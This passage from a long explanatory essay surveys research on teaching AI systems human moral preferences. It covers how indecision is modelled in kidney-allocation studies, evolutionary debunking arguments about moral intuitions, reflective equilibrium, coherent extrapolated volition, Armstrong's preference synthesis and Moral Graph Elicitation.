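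The simulations confirmed this advantage. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. An ordinary Bradley-Terry learner still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated respondents answered exactly as the model assumes. A learner that discarded undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34. After 25 questions, the average loss from the resulting choices was 0.03 per cent for the learner that used reports of indecision, 1.2 per cent for the ordinary learner and 1.8 per cent for the learner that discarded undecided answers.

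Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference, rather than only report being undecided, made almost no difference. The learner was hardly any slower when it estimated the thresholds as it went along. The ordinary learner did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

These results come from favourable conditions. Apart from some noise, the simulated people accurately reported whether they were undecided, and the learner was given the relevant features and the correct model of how indecision arises. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might claim to be undecided to save effort. Their learner also used active learning to select its questions, and they add that the gains could be smaller with random questions.

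Active learning may help little when a person's moral preferences shift between answers. In 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning with a Bayesian method needed fewer questions than random selection when people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the scores. When people drew slightly different weights each time they answered, active learning had almost no advantage. Someone who is torn may well be closer to the second case, giving more weight to the children on one day and to the years on another. Flanigan and Si simulated people with fixed weights, so their results do not show whether reports of indecision would help when the weights change.

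Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and did better than asking random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it still chose questions to suit the person's old preferences. They suggest ignoring some early answers or giving them less weight, but a designer would need to know that a change was likely.

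### What people do when they can decline to choose

Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews, in which each person talked through three pairs of patients. They and a language model looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, saying the choice was hard or expressing discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more of the three pairs. The count of eighteen may be too high, because the list of signs included phrases such as "I guess" and "probably", which people also use out of politeness.

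McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people do not have to choose. They showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient from each pair. The 62 in the second could also choose to toss a coin, and did so about 30 per cent of the time.

One group had to choose between two patients, while the other could also toss a coin. People who had to choose did not behave as if they were replacing each coin toss with a random pick. In their group, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 per cent of the votes. In the other group, the figure was 77 per cent if we count each coin toss as half a vote for each patient, and 89 per cent if we ignore the tosses. If people tossed a coin only when two patients seemed equally deserving, there should be a simple way to convert one group's answers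 into the other's, but neither of these methods does so.

In one pair, the patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most tossed a coin when that was allowed. A model trained only on the forced choices would give a lot of weight to one extra drink a week, although most people would rather leave the decision to chance.

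McElfresh and colleagues then asked why people choose the coin. In a larger study, 132 people each judged 40 pairs with the option of tossing a coin, and 106 of them used it at least once. The researchers fitted several models to each of these 106 people and checked which was best for whom:

| Model: the person tosses a coin when ... | Number of people it fitted best |
|---|---|
| the patients' scores are close | 29 |
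| the patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| both patients score low | 8 |
| both patients score high | 22 |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |
| *Comparison:* neural network | 30 |
| *Comparison:* standard score model | 5 |
| *Comparison:* random answers | 1 |

No single model fitted everyone, so people probably toss coins for different reasons. The model in the fifth row, the only one the researchers based on conflict, was not the best fit for anyone. This may be because it predicts that people will hesitate over almost every trade-off, even when one patient is far better overall. In Flanigan and Si's model, people hesitate only when the reasons are both strong and fairly evenly matched. Flanigan and Si describe it as a mixture of the models for close scores and for high scores. Those two models were the most successful of the five, which is encouraging, but nobody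 has fitted the mixture itself to these answers.

McElfresh and colleagues also report that some indecision models predict forced choices better than the standard model. They tested this on another 132 people who had to choose every time. For a typical person, the model in which people hesitate when scores are close gave new answers a probability of roughly 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the standard model. But the opposite model, in which people hesitate when scores are far apart, did equally well, so the improvement may have little to do with indecision. It may instead arise because the researchers limited all weights to between −1 and 1. Both indecision models double the effect of a difference in scores, so they can represent very consistent people better within that limit. These studies show that people want to decline some choices and that forcing them to choose changes the results, but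 they do not yet show that a learner that models conflict would better predict people's judgements in new cases.

### Asking for reasons as well as choices

A learner can also find out about inner conflict by asking people to explain their choices. This is part of value inference, the task of working out which values matter to a person and how much. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them wrote at least one explanation.

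Suppose a resident supports a subsidy for solar panels, which researchers associate with sustainability, but writes only about saving money. The choice and the explanation suggest different values. Liscio and colleagues compared methods that estimate a person's values from choices alone, explanations alone, or both. When the two disagreed, the combined methods gave priority to the explanation. This brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators.

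Putting explanations first is a normative assumption. Liscio and colleagues defend it with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. If so, someone who deliberated about sustainability should mention it. But they say they are not trying to model intuitive moral decisions, so their method is better suited to a resident who has thought about energy policy than to someone making a snap judgement about a runaway trolley.

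A mismatch can also mean that the program misread the explanation, or that the person does not act on their values. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the people whose choices and explanations differ most. They tested this on existing labels, without going back to the residents, and it did no better than standard ways of choosing which explanations to check. Asking people about mismatches may still be a sound idea, but there is no evidence yet that choosing whom to ask this way saves effort.

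Flanigan and Si point out that this method still adds up a person's values into one answer, which hides conflicts between them. They suggest "priority-aware learning", in which people first describe in their own words how a rule should and should not behave. The learner then translates each priority into a formula and uses comparisons to estimate the weights. If a person mentions something new when explaining an answer, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers. In the example of the two kidneys, a person could state that older patients should get 55 per cent, and the learner would not treat a slight preference for them as a rule that they always come first.

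This would not solve every problem. Single comparisons would still not reveal an exactly balanced priority, so the learner would have to find its weight in another way, perhaps by having people compare whole rules. Translating words into formulas is also difficult, since "a fair share" could mean a share of the kidneys or a share of the years gained. And people may change their priorities as they describe them. Keswani and colleagues found that two interviewees, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether dependents mattered. A third began to count a patient's working hours, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Flanigan and Si have not tested their proposal on people.

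### Acting on a recorded conflict

An "I can't decide" button lets people avoid choices they could make. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral decisions did not want to "play God" and preferred someone else to take responsibility, and they think some of their participants tossed coins for this reason. Others may have thought a coin toss was the fairest way to choose, which is a considered moral view rather than indecision. A learner that treated all these answers as evidence of evenly matched reasons would get the weights wrong. Asking people why they declined to choose or making them choose again later would help, but both take more of their time.

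Recording inner conflict need not take much extra effort, since one extra button worked nearly as well as two in Flanigan and Si's simulations. But those simulations measured only how quickly the learner found the weights. The difference between conflict and indifference matters more when the system has to act. If Tom is indifferent between two patients, the system can use any reasonable tie-breaker, such as time on the waiting list, and he will have no complaint. But if Nadia is torn, a tie-breaker that ignores both years and children may strike her as a failure to take the decision seriously.

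A system could respond to Nadia's conflict by deferring to a person. A hospital committee could review the few cases where strong reasons conflict and leave the rest to the software. This depends on the system recognising such cases, and language models that judge kidney cases rarely choose the option to express indecision, however researchers word it. Deferring is also impossible when there is no time, as in a car crash, and it does not help if the committee is torn too.

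The system could instead ask for more information. If it had recorded Nadia's reasons, it could use them to choose which facts to ask about. It could ask how old the children are, since the answer might remove one side of the conflict, but it would have no reason to ask about Patient B's job.

If nothing more can be learned, the system could toss a coin. McElfresh and colleagues note that many philosophers accept this when two options are, or seem, equal in value. A coin toss is harder to justify when the options differ in important ways, although many participants chose it then too. A designer might prefer the system to follow whichever side has slightly more evidence. When Patient B would gain only six years, the system would then choose Patient A every time, and it could record that the person had not firmly endorsed the choice. Flanigan and Si use the weighted total to measure errors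 but deliberately do not claim that people prefer the rule with the highest total.

Even when each case involves only one kidney, compromise is possible over many cases. If a hospital faced Nadia's dilemma 100 times, it could give 50 kidneys to the patients who would gain more years and 50 to those with young children. This would partly satisfy each of her values, much as in the war dilemma. The hospital could alternate between the two groups or use a lottery. A lottery gives patients in the same position the same chance, whereas alternation makes the outcome depend on the order of cases.

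A system that acts for a group also has to decide how to count undecided people. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a survey in which option X beats option Y by ten votes to six when everyone has to choose. When people may decline, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven people are undecided. If we split the undecided votes evenly, Y wins. That seems reasonable if the seven are indifferent, because they can let the others decide. If they are torn between strong reasons on both sides, it would be misleading to report that the group mildly prefers Y. Flanigan and Si suggest that recording whether people are indifferent or torn could help them reach agreement, since people can give way easily on questions where they are indifferent, while compromise needs more care where they are torn.

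## Whether evolved origins discredit moral intuitions

A learner that records Nadia's conflict treats her concern for years of life and her concern for children as equally genuine. Some philosophers distrust beliefs that natural selection shaped, so they think a learner should not take every moral intuition so seriously. If they are right, a designer should leave some intuitions out of the training data or give them less weight.

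### Why evolved intuitions conflict

In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019) argue that there is probably no single moral faculty. Our ancestors lived in small foraging bands, where they raised children, shared food, traded favours and fought rivals, and behaviour that helped them in one activity could harm them in another. For example, friends stop helping someone who never returns a favour, but close relatives often carry on. Killing a man from a rival group commonly brings pride and praise, while killing a member of one's own group brings shame and anger. Cosmides and colleagues therefore expect selection to have produced several mental systems, each with its own rules about how to treat people.

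The theory is most precise for relatives. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C

B is what the relative gains and C is what the helper loses, both measured in offspring. The number r is the chance that the two share a particular gene through common ancestors, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose helping a full sister loses the helper the equivalent of one child and gains the sister three. Then r × B is 1.5, and selection favours helping. If the sister would gain only 1.5, r × B is 0.75, and selection favours refusing. People don't have to do this sum or want to spread their genes to help relatives. Cosmides and colleagues stress that love is what motivates a mother, though selection explains why she loves her children.

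When a hunter's success depends mostly on luck, everyone gains from sharing food widely, because anyone may come home with nothing. When success depends on effort, sharing widely rewards people who do not try. Cosmides and colleagues predict that people's sense of fairness will depend on whether they think someone was unlucky or lazy.

These dispositions conflict when one person triggers several at once, as a lazy sister does when she asks for food. The kidney case may be similar. Patient B's children could trigger a disposition to protect the young, while his drinking could make his illness look like his own doing and trigger a reluctance to share. This is only a guess, because the kidney studies recorded people's choices and reasons, not the origins of their dispositions. The theory could also explain some of the day-to-day changes in people's answers, since the triggers include their own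 state. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that people support redistribution more when their blood sugar is low.

### How an origin could discredit a belief

Every belief has a cause, so having a cause cannot be enough to discredit it. In Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the problem arises when the cause has no connection with the truth. If you learn that you believe a stranger is honest only because of a coin toss, you no longer have a reason to believe it, although the stranger may still be honest. A debunking argument applies this to an intuition:

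- **Cause:** We believe a moral claim because we have an intuition that it is true, and evolution explains the intuition.
- **Unreliability:** Evolution does not lead us towards moral truth.
- **Conclusion:** The intuition does not justify the belief.

The debunking argument needs its premise about unreliability, because eyesight also evolved and is generally reliable. Ancestors who could see a cliff were more likely to survive and leave descendants, so selection favoured accurate eyes. The debunker claims that no similar explanation connects moral intuitions with moral truth.

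*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) retells a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that shows how the argument is supposed to work. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly call this wrong and mention the dangers of inbreeding. When they remember the contraception, many say they just know it is wrong. Evolution may explain this reaction. In a study that Cosmides and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of the children women had with their own fathers or brothers died or had severe disabilities or congenital disorders, compared with 8.7 per cent of the same women's other children. Selection would therefore favour disgust at incest, and people may feel it even when pregnancy is very unlikely. If they have no other reason for their verdict, learning this should make them less confident,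 though it does not show that the siblings did nothing wrong.

### Singer on physical closeness

Singer uses this kind of argument against the intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. For most of our evolutionary history, people could kill only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong emotional response to violence of that kind. Diverting a trolley with a switch resembles nothing our ancestors did and does not provoke the same response. The argument can be set out like this:

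- We object to pushing the man, but not to diverting the trolley, because pushing is violence at close range.
- Whether violence happens at close range has no moral importance.
- So our different reactions give us no reason to think that pushing is worse.

Singer concludes that we should push the man. He also sees little point in reflective equilibrium if the judgements it relies on have origins like this.

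In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, the philosopher Selim Berker (2009) replies that the science contributes nothing to this argument. He points out that the claim that closeness has no moral importance is itself a moral intuition, and no experiment supports it. Someone who accepts it can dismiss the objection to pushing without knowing anything about evolution or the brain, while someone who rejects it can answer that Singer's own intuitions leave out something important, such as the difference between one person's life and another's. Berker adds that the intuitions Singer trusts presumably evolved too, directly or indirectly.

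Berker also doubts that closeness explains people's reactions. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Pushing it is violence at close range, yet Berker thinks people usually judge it permissible. If people are responding to some other feature of the footbridge case, we might well think that feature important once we identified it.

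Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, thanks Berker for making him sharpen his arguments but calls the critique of his scientific methods "extremely misleading". Berker probably understates what experiments can contribute, because people often do not know what they are responding to. Berker discusses a 2009 study in which Greene and his colleagues concluded that people object when someone intentionally harms a victim using the force of their own muscles. Few people would have given that as their reason. But the same study found that people who doubted whether pushing would save the five were more likely to object, which is a sensible doubt. Experiments can therefore help identify which facts influence a judgement, but we still have to decide whether those facts should count. A designer faces the same decision about a respondent who reliably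 favours thinner patients.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

A different argument, from Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, does not require us to decide in advance that closeness is unimportant. Greene compares emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they suit, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. He argues as follows:

- Automatic responses are reliable only if evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for the problem.
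- Some moral problems are unfamiliar, meaning that none of these has prepared us adequately.
- So on unfamiliar problems we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.

Greene says our instincts would need a "cognitive miracle" to be reliably good on problems of this sort. He thinks the argument favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. That conclusion also depends on his dual-process model, which links conscious reasoning with judgements about the greater good.

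The argument requires us to tell which problems are unfamiliar, and this is hard even for self-driving cars and kidney exchanges, whose newness makes the argument attractive for AI. None of our ancestors allocated a kidney, but they all had to decide who should get scarce food, so the kidney case is unfamiliar if we describe it as allocating organs and familiar if we describe it as dividing something scarce. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know how the intuition works and when it goes wrong, and then we would hardly need the idea of unfamiliarity. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, concludes that we should abandon the idea of unfamiliarity.

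Experience can still be a reason to trust some judgements more than others. A nurse who has looked after transplant patients for twenty years has seen whether former heavy drinkers take care of their new kidneys, so she can assess Ruth's worry that Patient B will damage his new kidney better than most survey respondents can. But she has had no comparable feedback on Daniel's view that people who cause their own illness have a weaker claim, because nothing that happens to her patients could show him wrong.

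Greene also argues that when two people both know the relevant facts but disagree about what to do because their intuitions conflict, at least one of them is mistaken. Until they can tell which, both should trust their intuitions less. This argument does not apply to a conflict within one person. Nadia's concerns favour different patients, but both can be good reasons, so the conflict is not evidence that either concern is mistaken.

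### Whether the argument spreads to every value

Singer and Greene want to discredit some intuitions and keep others. Kahane doubts that they can discredit only some, because evolution could explain most of what we value. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street used this thought against moral objectivism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Her argument, as Kahane presents it, has these steps:

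- Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value.
- If objectivism is true, either selection led us towards moral truth or the two are unrelated.
- It is implausible that selection led us towards moral truth, because people who valued their own survival would have left more descendants whether or not survival was truly valuable.
- If the two are unrelated, most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.
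- So objectivists must accept that most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

Street thinks this consequence is too implausible to accept, so she rejects objectivism. The philosopher Richard Joyce instead accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified but thinks we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a fiction.

If Street is right, the evolved origin of an intuition does not discredit it, because there is no independent moral truth for the intuition to get wrong. Kahane points out that Singer's and Greene's arguments therefore work only against people who believe in such a truth. These arguments can't persuade someone who objects to pushing the man but thinks morality depends on human attitudes.

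Singer tries to exempt one belief, that the death of five people is worse than the death of one. He calls it a rational intuition and compares it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Selection favours concern for relatives and allies, but concern for all strangers brings no reproductive advantage, so Singer argues that this belief does not come from evolution. In 2012, he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek developed the idea into a reply to Street. They argued that our ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but also lets us recognise truths that were no use to our ancestors, such as those of advanced mathematics.

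Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. If this is pointless, counting all the grass in the world because his own is nothing special would be pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that we recognise the value of everyone's good directly through reason, without starting from concern for a few. Kahane's second objection is harder to meet. A principle of impartial concern gives no guidance until we know what is good for people, and evolution can easily explain why we believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

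Even if the argument doesn't discredit impartial concern, such concern cannot settle the kidney case by itself. Both patients are strangers, and an entirely impartial person could favour either the extra years or the two children.

### Keeping or discounting evolved intuitions

A designer who agrees with Street has no reason to remove an intuition from the training data just because it evolved. Cosmides and colleagues add a practical reason to keep such intuitions: most people will reject a moral code that violates them too deeply. They doubt, for instance, that parents could stop favouring their own children, and suspect that the children would suffer if they did. They do not claim that behaviour is moral because it evolved.

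A designer who keeps every moral intuition also keeps people's hostility to outsiders. Singer and Greene have argued that we should distrust intuitions because they vary so much between people and cultures. Cosmides and colleagues reply that variation is no reason for distrust if it has a systematic explanation, just as whale fins and chimpanzee arms look different but share a bone structure. This reply shows that varied intuitions need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are trustworthy, since prejudice can also follow a systematic pattern.

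A designer who agrees with Singer would discount some intuitions because of their origins. If the designer deleted every judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, a model trained on the remaining judgements would rate pushing him as acceptable. The designer would have settled a dispute between moral theories by removing one side's evidence, based on a premise that many of the respondents reject.

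In the kidney case, knowing that an intuition evolved does not help a designer decide whether to discount it. Evolution could explain the wish for a longer life, the concern for young children and the resentment of people who seem to have caused their own troubles. A designer who discounted all three would have almost nothing left to learn from, and one who discounted only the resentment would need a reason other than its origin. Kahane thinks this problem is general. If debunking arguments work at all, he expects them to overturn many of our most basic values rather than leave one familiar theory unaffected.

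### Filtering intuitions by reliability

Instead of asking where intuitions come from, a designer could try to collect them under conditions that make them more reliable. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. **Collect.** Researchers gather moral judgements that people make automatically and with confidence, in experiments designed to reduce bias. For example, they can reduce overconfidence by telling participants that a question is controversial.
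2. **Justify.** Researchers work out what reasons could support each intuition and let others criticise them, because people are better at finding flaws in someone else's argument than in their own.
3. **Deliberate.** Political institutions settle the disagreements that remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a disagreement a "reasonable intuition conflict" if the two intuitions support opposing views of how an AI system could serve cooperation, both are demonstrably free of bias, and both have compelling reasons behind them.

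They present this as a research agenda they haven't carried out, but we can try it on Daniel's intuition that someone who caused his own illness has a weaker claim to a kidney. Suppose Daniel judges this immediately and confidently. His judgement may still involve hindsight bias, because Patient B's drinking looks more reckless now that his kidneys have failed. Cecchini and colleagues report that an expert's estimate of the original risk can reduce this bias, so the researchers tell Daniel how likely it was that four drinks a day would lead to kidney failure. They also show him pictures of admired people who used to drink heavily, since examples that contradict a stereotype can weaken prejudice.

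If Daniel's view survives, the researchers look for a reason behind it, perhaps that people should bear the consequences of risks they knowingly take. A critic asks whether he would also give lower priority to someone who injured their kidneys while rock climbing. If he would not, this reason does not explain his intuition, but a dislike of drinkers might. If he would, the last step is to compare his view with the opposing view that a hospital should treat patients according to need, whatever they did in the past. Serious reasons support both views, so the conflict looks reasonable and a political body has to settle it.

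The procedure is useful because it might expose a prejudice that Daniel himself would reject. It does not establish whether his principle is right, and Cecchini and colleagues do not expect moral reasoning to resolve every conflict. They acknowledge the objection that their method is circular, because researchers need moral and scientific standards to decide what counts as a bias. They reply that some standards are unavoidable, and that it is better to take them from liberal democracy and scientific practice than to adopt arbitrary ones without saying so. This is a good answer for racial prejudice but less helpful for Daniel, because people who accept both democracy and science still disagree about whether past drinking should count.

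The procedure also does not entirely avoid the question of origins. Cecchini and colleagues cite evolutionary research as a reason to trust moral intuitions, because it suggests that moral judgement inclines people towards cooperation. Singer treats much the same history as a reason to be suspicious of them. Cooperation within a group can also accompany violence towards outsiders, as Cosmides and colleagues describe, so an AI system should not necessarily copy an intuition that promotes cooperation.

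Cecchini and colleagues prefer confident judgements because these tend to be more stable, but this preference also makes it harder to learn how people settle conflicts. Nadia is not confident when she chooses between the two patients, so filtering by confidence would discard her verdict, along with many others on hard cases. The procedure accepts principles as well as verdicts, so she could still contribute the general intuitions that years of life matter and that children's needs matter, but it would not record how she weighs them against each other.

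### Whether evolved weights are right

Guzmán and colleagues hold that selection also built the system that weighs a person's values against each other. This origin does not justify trusting the system on the grounds that selection refined it over many generations, or distrusting it on the grounds that selection favours reproduction rather than moral truth. However, the argument from evolved origins affects some parts of the system more than others.

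Ancestors who misjudged how much food they had to share would have done worse, so selection probably favoured people who accurately worked out their options and found the best one, as it favoured accurate eyesight. But selection would favour whichever weights left the most descendants. In the war dilemma, people's consistent choices are evidence that the search for the best option works well, but not that the weights are right, since someone who gave civilians' lives no weight could also be perfectly consistent.

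The rule for helping relatives shows why a weight's origin doesn't settle whether it is correct. The value of r is ½ for a full brother and ¼ for a half-brother, so selection would favour giving a half-brother's gain half as much weight as a full brother's. Few people would accept shared genes as a moral reason for this. But a woman might still owe more to the full brother she grew up with, because they have looked after each other and made each other promises. Her evolved weights could then be roughly right, even though selection favoured them for unrelated reasons. To find out whether she has such reasons, we could tell her where the weights may have come from and ask whether she still accepts them.

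## Using people's considered judgement to settle their conflicts

A considered judgement is the verdict a person reaches after thinking about the facts, their own reasons and the objections to those reasons. For example, a woman gives a considered judgement when she learns where her feelings about her brothers may have come from and then decides whether to stand by them. An AI system that has to settle a moral conflict could follow people's considered judgements or their immediate ones.

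People's first reactions can differ from their considered judgements, which is why Guzmán and colleagues told participants in the war dilemma to go by what felt right. First reactions are quick to collect, and people have them about almost any case. But many people react differently a week later, or when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, and it would be odd to base a hospital's policy on how someone felt on a particular day. When people reflect, though, they may give up a sound judgement if they can't defend it to a persistent questioner.

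### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how to reflect on moral questions. A person starts with judgements they made when they were calm, knew the relevant facts and had nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and they continue until the principles and judgements agree.

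Suppose that Nadia, who cares about both years of life and children, considers only patients without children. She tries the principle that the kidney should go to whoever would gain more years, and then judges two pairs:

- A patient with a healthy heart would gain 20 years. Another, born with a heart condition, would gain one month. Nadia gives the kidney to the patient who would gain 20 years.
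- The patient with the healthy heart would again gain 20 years, but the one with the heart condition would gain 15. Nadia thinks it unfair to turn someone down for a condition they were born with, so she would toss a coin.

Her principle fits her judgement about the one-month case but clashes with her judgement about the 15-year case. She could change her mind about the 15-year case. She could instead adopt the principle that a condition someone was born with must never count against them, but then she would have to toss a coin in the one-month case too. Or she could make an exception for small differences that result from such conditions. This fits both judgements, but so far her only reason for the exception seems to be that it lets her keep them.

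In 1979, the philosopher Norman Daniels argued that people should also test their principles against background theories, such as a theory of what a health service is for. He called the result wide reflective equilibrium. Nadia might decide that years matter because a hospital should not waste a scarce kidney. A gain of one month would be close to a waste, but a gain of 15 years would not. This gives her a reason for the exception that does not come from either case.

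People have to make choices at several points in this process. Nadia had to decide which judgements she was surest of, and someone had to choose the cases and theories she considered.

### Predicting what people would want

Nobody has time to reflect like this on every question. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should predict where people's reflection would lead and act on that. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would choose if we knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people we would like to be and had developed further together.

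Each condition changes the prediction in a different way. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster lets people find solutions that would otherwise have taken them another week. Being more the people they wish they were removes desires they disown. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Developing together adds the arguments and influences people would encounter in each other's company.

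Yudkowsky also describes three ways a prediction of someone's volition can be doubtful. Spread is uncertainty about where reflection would lead, as when Nadia's could equally well end with either kidney patient. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would regret her choice whichever patient she picked. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

To combine people's volitions, the AI would look for strong agreement rather than a simple majority. A clear, strong wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent, and it would take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay, because they might make it too hard to change a bad starting procedure. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open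 rather than guess, and call a programmer or shut down.

The programmers would write the first version of the procedure and choose whose volition it extrapolates. Yudkowsky would include everyone now alive, and would let the result rewrite or replace the procedure. He accepts that the starting point could still have a huge effect, and writes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a trusted person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. But even a better future would contain things that horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

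The essay describes a goal but gives no method for calculating it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves the idea for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. The idea therefore gives the designer of kidney software a goal but no way to reach it.

### Synthesising one person's preferences

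Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal someone's values, has a more detailed proposal for a single person at a particular time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to supply the assumptions, definitions and method. In outline, the AI would:

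1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich or poor, within the person's own mental picture of the world. The AI also estimates how strong each preference is.
2. Extend these preferences to new situations, with less weight on preferences about very strange ones.
3. Put their strengths on a common scale and add them up, so that contradictory preferences produce a compromise.
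4. Adjust the weights to fit the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

An invented example shows what the last step adds. A respondent gives years of life a weight of 0.5, with 20 years counting as 1, and gives being thin a weight of 0.3. A thin patient would gain 8 years and an obese patient 16. The 8 extra years add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the obese patient's score, so the thin patient wins by 0.3 to 0.2. But the respondent also strongly wishes not to judge people by their bodies, so the AI cuts the weight on being thin to 0.1. The obese patient now wins by 0.2 to 0.1. If the respondent had no such wish and thought obesity was a good reason for lower priority, the weight would stay at 0.3.

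This helps to tell a prejudice from a value, which comparisons of patients could not do. Armstrong uses people's own attitudes to their preferences to draw the distinction. He acknowledges that identifying someone's preferences with comparisons in their mental picture of the world is still a normative assumption. Designers would also have to decide how to put different preferences on one scale and how far a preference about preferences can change the others. He hopes these details will not matter much, because strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would rule out the worst results.

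Armstrong's procedure stops well short of reflective equilibrium. The AI would ask only short hypothetical questions, because a long discussion could give the person new preferences. It would correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but the result for a contented bigot would still be bigoted. Someone who wanted a simpler or more consistent morality would get a result closer to what a philosopher might recommend, because the procedure would count that wish among the person's preferences.

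The output is a single utility function, which Armstrong chose because an AI that modifies itself is more likely to keep it stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. If years of life and the needs of children are like this for Nadia, adding them up would require inventing relative weights that she does not have. Extending preferences to new situations is also hard. A person may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system has experiences, and Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning cannot yet solve this. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

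### Asking people which value is wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation relies on real people's judgements instead of predicted ones. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the 6 January rioters had used.

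A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what they, or someone they admired, had paid attention to when making choices. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to look for when choosing. For example, a card about curiosity lists signs of genuine interest and chances to guide people towards their passions. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

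Participants compared values by reading stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance the old one against something else. In one story, a person who believed in instilling discipline realises that they wanted a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful way to get it.

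When most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another in a context, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, creating the moral graph. They picked the winning values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the votes for A over B also help D, whereas in an ordinary vote they would help only A.

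The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop of arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. Seventy per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick out experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, but it is only one example.

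The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. A fairer test would also include the reverse story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people.

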